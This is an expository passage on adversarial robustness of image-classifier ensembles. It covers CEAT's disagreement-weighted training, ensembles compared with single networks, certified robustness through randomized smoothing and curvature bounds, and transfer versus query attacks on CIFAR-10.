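*Learning from Peers* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) introduced collaborative ensemble adversarial training (CEAT), which uses disagreement between members to decide which images to emphasise in training. When two of three members disagree about an attacked image, the third has the deciding vote, so CEAT makes it train harder on that image.

For member a, let h_b and h_c be the probabilities that the other two give to the correct class of the attacked image x̃. CEAT adds this penalty to member a's ordinary loss on adversarial examples:

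$$\mu\, e^{\mu |h_b(\tilde{x}) - h_c(\tilde{x})|}\; \|f_a(\tilde{x}) - f_a(x)\|^2$$

The last factor measures how much the attack changes member a's output. With μ = 5, the exponential is 1 if the other members agree exactly, and about 33 if they assign the correct class probabilities of 90% and 20%. A matching term for unaltered images preserves accuracy on those images.

Li and colleagues tested CEAT on an ensemble of three ResNet-20s trained on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 0.031. The ensemble's accuracy was 85.74% on clean images, 59.25% under 20-step PGD and 51.75% under AutoAttack. FASTEN, the best earlier ensemble in their tests, reached 47.71% under AutoAttack. Adding a fourth member raised CEAT's AutoAttack accuracy to about 53%.

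Most of CEAT's 59.25% comes from adversarial training rather than from the collaboration. Three members trained on adversarial examples made against the whole ensemble, without any of the new terms, already had 56.36% accuracy under PGD. Penalising changes in each member's output, with no weighting for disagreement, raised this to 59.74%, and adding the weighting raised it to 60.48%. In the version that also protects clean accuracy, the weighting added 0.8 points. As with TRS and EDLCM, making each member's output steadier contributed more than using the differences between members.

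Raising μ made CEAT more robust to PGD but slightly less robust to AutoAttack, so part of the gain under PGD may come from gradients that are less useful to the attack. CEAT loses 7.5 points from PGD to AutoAttack, while FASTEN loses 3.7.

The CEAT paper has no single-network baseline either, and comparisons across papers are unreliable. For example, TRS scores 39.1% under AutoAttack in Li and colleagues' tests but 9.1% in Deng and Mu's, at nearly the same budget. Li and colleagues added adversarial training to TRS, while Deng and Mu may have used the original method, which has none.

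Even before CEAT's additions, its three members are more accurate on both clean and attacked images than the eight adversarially trained ResNet-20s in the DVERGE experiments. The attacks differ, but adversarially trained networks usually lose little accuracy from extra PGD steps, so the networks or training schedules probably differed too.

### Would one larger network do as well?

The available comparisons are few and mostly flawed:

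| Ensemble | Robust accuracy | Single network | Robust accuracy | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five boosted ResNet-18s | 54.4% (PGD) | ResNet-152 | 52.3% (PGD) | Weak attack, different losses |
| Three ResNet-50s | 51.6% | One ResNet-50 | 49.3% | Ensemble three times as large, separate projects |
| MixedNUTS | 69.7% | WideResNet-70-16 | 70.7% | Ensemble is larger |
| Three ResNet-20s, CEAT | 51.8% | ResNet-18 | 52.5% | Single network about 14 times as large |

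The last three rows give AutoAttack accuracy or the lowest figure on the leaderboard. The ResNet-18 in the last row was trained without extra images and matches CEAT's clean accuracy almost exactly. If CEAT's results hold up, three very small networks can equal a much larger one, which would be a strong argument for ensembles where memory is limited. But nobody appears to have trained a single network with as many weights as the three ResNet-20s, using the same loss and the same amount of computation. Such a comparison seems to be missing for iGAT too.

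### What a certificate proves

All the scores so far are upper bounds on robust accuracy, because a better attack could lower them. A certificate is a proof that no change within a given radius can alter the classification of a particular image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, so no future attack can reduce it.

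Certification can reduce accuracy on unaltered images. A certified five-layer network on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard classifies only 44.73% of them correctly, less than half the figure for the leading network. Its proven accuracy at 8/255 is 32.24% and its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a point.

Randomised smoothing is a method for certifying much larger networks under ℓ2 changes. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The defender adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to every input value, classifies many noisy copies of the image, and answers with the most common class. Suppose the network gives that class to at least a fraction p of the noisy copies, where p is above one half. The answer then cannot change within the radius

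$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a normal variable falls with probability p. An attacker who moves the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies, but the old and new clouds overlap. In the worst case, all the noisy copies that the network gets wrong lie on the side towards which the attacker moves. A change of length r then lowers p to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which reaches one half exactly when r = R. With σ = 0.25, a p of 90% certifies a radius of 0.32, and 99% certifies 0.58.

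The defender can only estimate p by sampling, so the guarantee holds with a chosen confidence, usually 99.9%. If the network gives the same answer for all 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the largest radius the defender can certify at that confidence is about 3.8σ. This takes 100,000 runs of the network per image, but the proof holds for any network, regardless of architecture.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Spread evenly over a 224-by-224 colour image, a perturbation of that size changes each value by about a third of one intensity level, while the usual ℓ∞ attack on ImageNet allows changes of up to 4 levels.

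### Why averaging enlarges the certified radius

The benefit of ensembling is easier to explain for certified robustness than for robustness measured by attacks. Randomized smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input, and a copy gets the wrong label when the noise reduces the correct class's lead below zero. If the members' leads fluctuate differently under the same noise, averaging them cancels some of the fluctuation. This raises p, the probability that a noisy copy is labelled correctly, and so increases the certified radius.

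Suppose each member's lead over its main rival is normally distributed under the noise, with mean m and standard deviation s, and any two members' leads have correlation ρ. For one member p = Φ(m/s), so R = σm/s. Averaging M members leaves the mean alone and reduces the standard deviation, which gives

$$R_M = \frac{\sigma m}{s} \sqrt{\frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}}$$

Diverse gradients lengthen the shortest attack on linear members by the same factor, with the cosine in place of the correlation. For linear members, the correlation equals the cosine, and the certified radius is the exact distance to the decision boundary. The table gives the radius for σ = 0.25 when one member classifies 80% of noisy copies correctly.

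| Members | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.28 | 0.23 |

Horváth and colleagues (2022) made this variance argument in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* and tested it on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Ensembles of 3 to 10 networks had an average certified radius 5% to 21% larger than that of their strongest member, with the radius set to zero for misclassified images. The averages reached 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 1.11 on ImageNet. An attacker cannot undo this gain, because the proof covers every change within the radius.

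An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times as much computation per noisy copy as a single network, or a million network runs at the usual sample size. Horváth and colleagues also found ways to stop sampling early, which reduced the number of samples up to 55-fold when the defender fixes the radius in advance. Spending the extra computation on more samples for a single network would help much less than ensembling. Taking ten times as many samples raises the largest certifiable radius only from 3.8σ to about 4.4σ, and adds almost nothing to the radius for images near the decision boundary.

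The group behind TRS asked which ensembles can have large certified radii at all, in *On the Certified Robustness for Ensemble Models and Beyond* (2022). A simplified version of their condition follows from a second-order bound. Let m̄ be the members' average lead at the image, ḡ the gradient of that average, and β a limit on its curvature everywhere. Then

$$\|\bar{g}\| \le \frac{\bar{m}}{r} - \frac{\beta r}{2}$$

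is enough to guarantee the answer within radius r, and replacing the minus sign with a plus gives a condition that any such guarantee must satisfy. A defender can therefore enlarge the guaranteed radius by making the members' gradients cancel or by increasing their leads. The two conditions nearly coincide when β is small, so low curvature makes gradient diversity a reliable guide to robustness.

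Smoothing limits curvature automatically, because averaging over Gaussian noise keeps the curvature of any class's probability to at most about 0.48/σ², however jagged the underlying network is.

The group found that ordinary ensembles improved certified robustness only marginally. Their training method, which rewards large leads and penalises the length of the members' summed gradients, did better than single networks and ordinary ensembles. The length of the sum follows from the theory more directly than a cosine does, because it appears in the condition.

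### Certificates from curvature

Low curvature can also provide a certificate without noise. The argument for CURE gives a lower bound on attack distance that uses the curvature at the image. Replacing that curvature with K, a limit on the curvature at every point an attack could reach, turns the argument into a proof. The certificate applies this bound to the correct class's lead instead of the loss.

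In *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Singla and Feizi (2020) derived such a limit on curvature for whole networks and used it to compute a sharper certificate by convex optimisation. They also penalised the limit during training. Their method needs smooth activation functions because the slope of ReLU jumps at its corner, so no finite K can bound its curvature there.

Depth is the main obstacle. Each layer's bending gets multiplied by the stretching in the layers before and after it, and a bound that holds everywhere has to assume that all these effects line up. Suppose every layer can stretch its input by a factor of 2 and the activation is softplus, with a second derivative of at most 0.25. A simple layer-by-layer bound then gives these certificates for a lead of 1 and a gradient of length 1:

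| Layers | Limit on curvature, K | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 12 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 56 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 261,632 | 0.003 |

The ten-layer network's real curvature may be tiny, but the bound is too loose to establish this. Training can keep K small by shrinking the weights, but this limits what the network can learn. Singla and Feizi reported certified accuracies on MNIST of 69.79%, 57.78% and 53.19% for networks of two, three and four layers. Those are good results for digits, but certified accuracy falls with depth, which is why nobody certifies a ResNet-18 this way. EDLCM as it stands could not obtain a useful curvature certificate, because its penalty does not limit K.

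### When the attacker cannot see the weights

The case for diversity is stronger against transfer attacks, where low curvature can be a disadvantage. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (Zimmer and Karame, 2025) compared two attackers without access to the target's weights. One computed adversarial examples on ten substitute networks, and the other used Square Attack with 500 queries to the target. Both attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 8/255. None of the target networks in the table below had adversarial training.

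Zimmer and Karame changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate. A single ResNet-18 trained at a learning rate of 0.1 had 0% accuracy under transfer attacks and 26% under query attacks. At a rate of 0.0001, its accuracy was 48% under transfer attacks and 13% under query attacks. A low learning rate makes the model less smooth, so its gradients are less similar to those of the substitute models used to craft transfer attacks. But the rougher loss also puts misclassified inputs closer to the original image, which helps an attacker who can query the target model.

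The theoretical argument for the first effect is weaker than the experiment. It relies on the transfer bound from *TRS*, which increases as the loss becomes rougher if everything else stays fixed. The bound falls only if the models' gradients become different enough to compensate.

For ensembles, the data that each member saw made a great difference. These results are all for a learning rate of 0.1:

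| Target | Clean | Transfer attack | Query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| Three members, all trained on the full data | 95% | 0% | 37% |
| Seven members, all trained on the full data | 96% | 0% | 40% |
| Three members, each trained on separate data | 92% | 7% | 48% |
| Seven members, each trained on separate data | 86% | 63% | 41% |

Adding members trained on the same images did not improve robustness to transfer attacks. Splitting the training data among seven members, without any diversity penalty, raised robust accuracy to 63% but lowered clean accuracy to nine points below that of a single network. The attacker's substitute models were trained with default settings on the full data, so an attacker who copied the defender's training scheme might do better. When an attacker copied DVERGE's training scheme, DVERGE's accuracy under transfer attacks fell by half.

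Adversarial training still gave more robustness than the tuned ensemble. After tuning, the best ensemble with evenly split data had 62% accuracy under transfer attacks, 44% under query attacks and 87% on clean images. An adversarially trained model had 69%, 68% and 86%. The tuned ensemble takes less compute to train because it needs no adversarial examples, while the adversarially trained models could take up to 40 GPU hours each.
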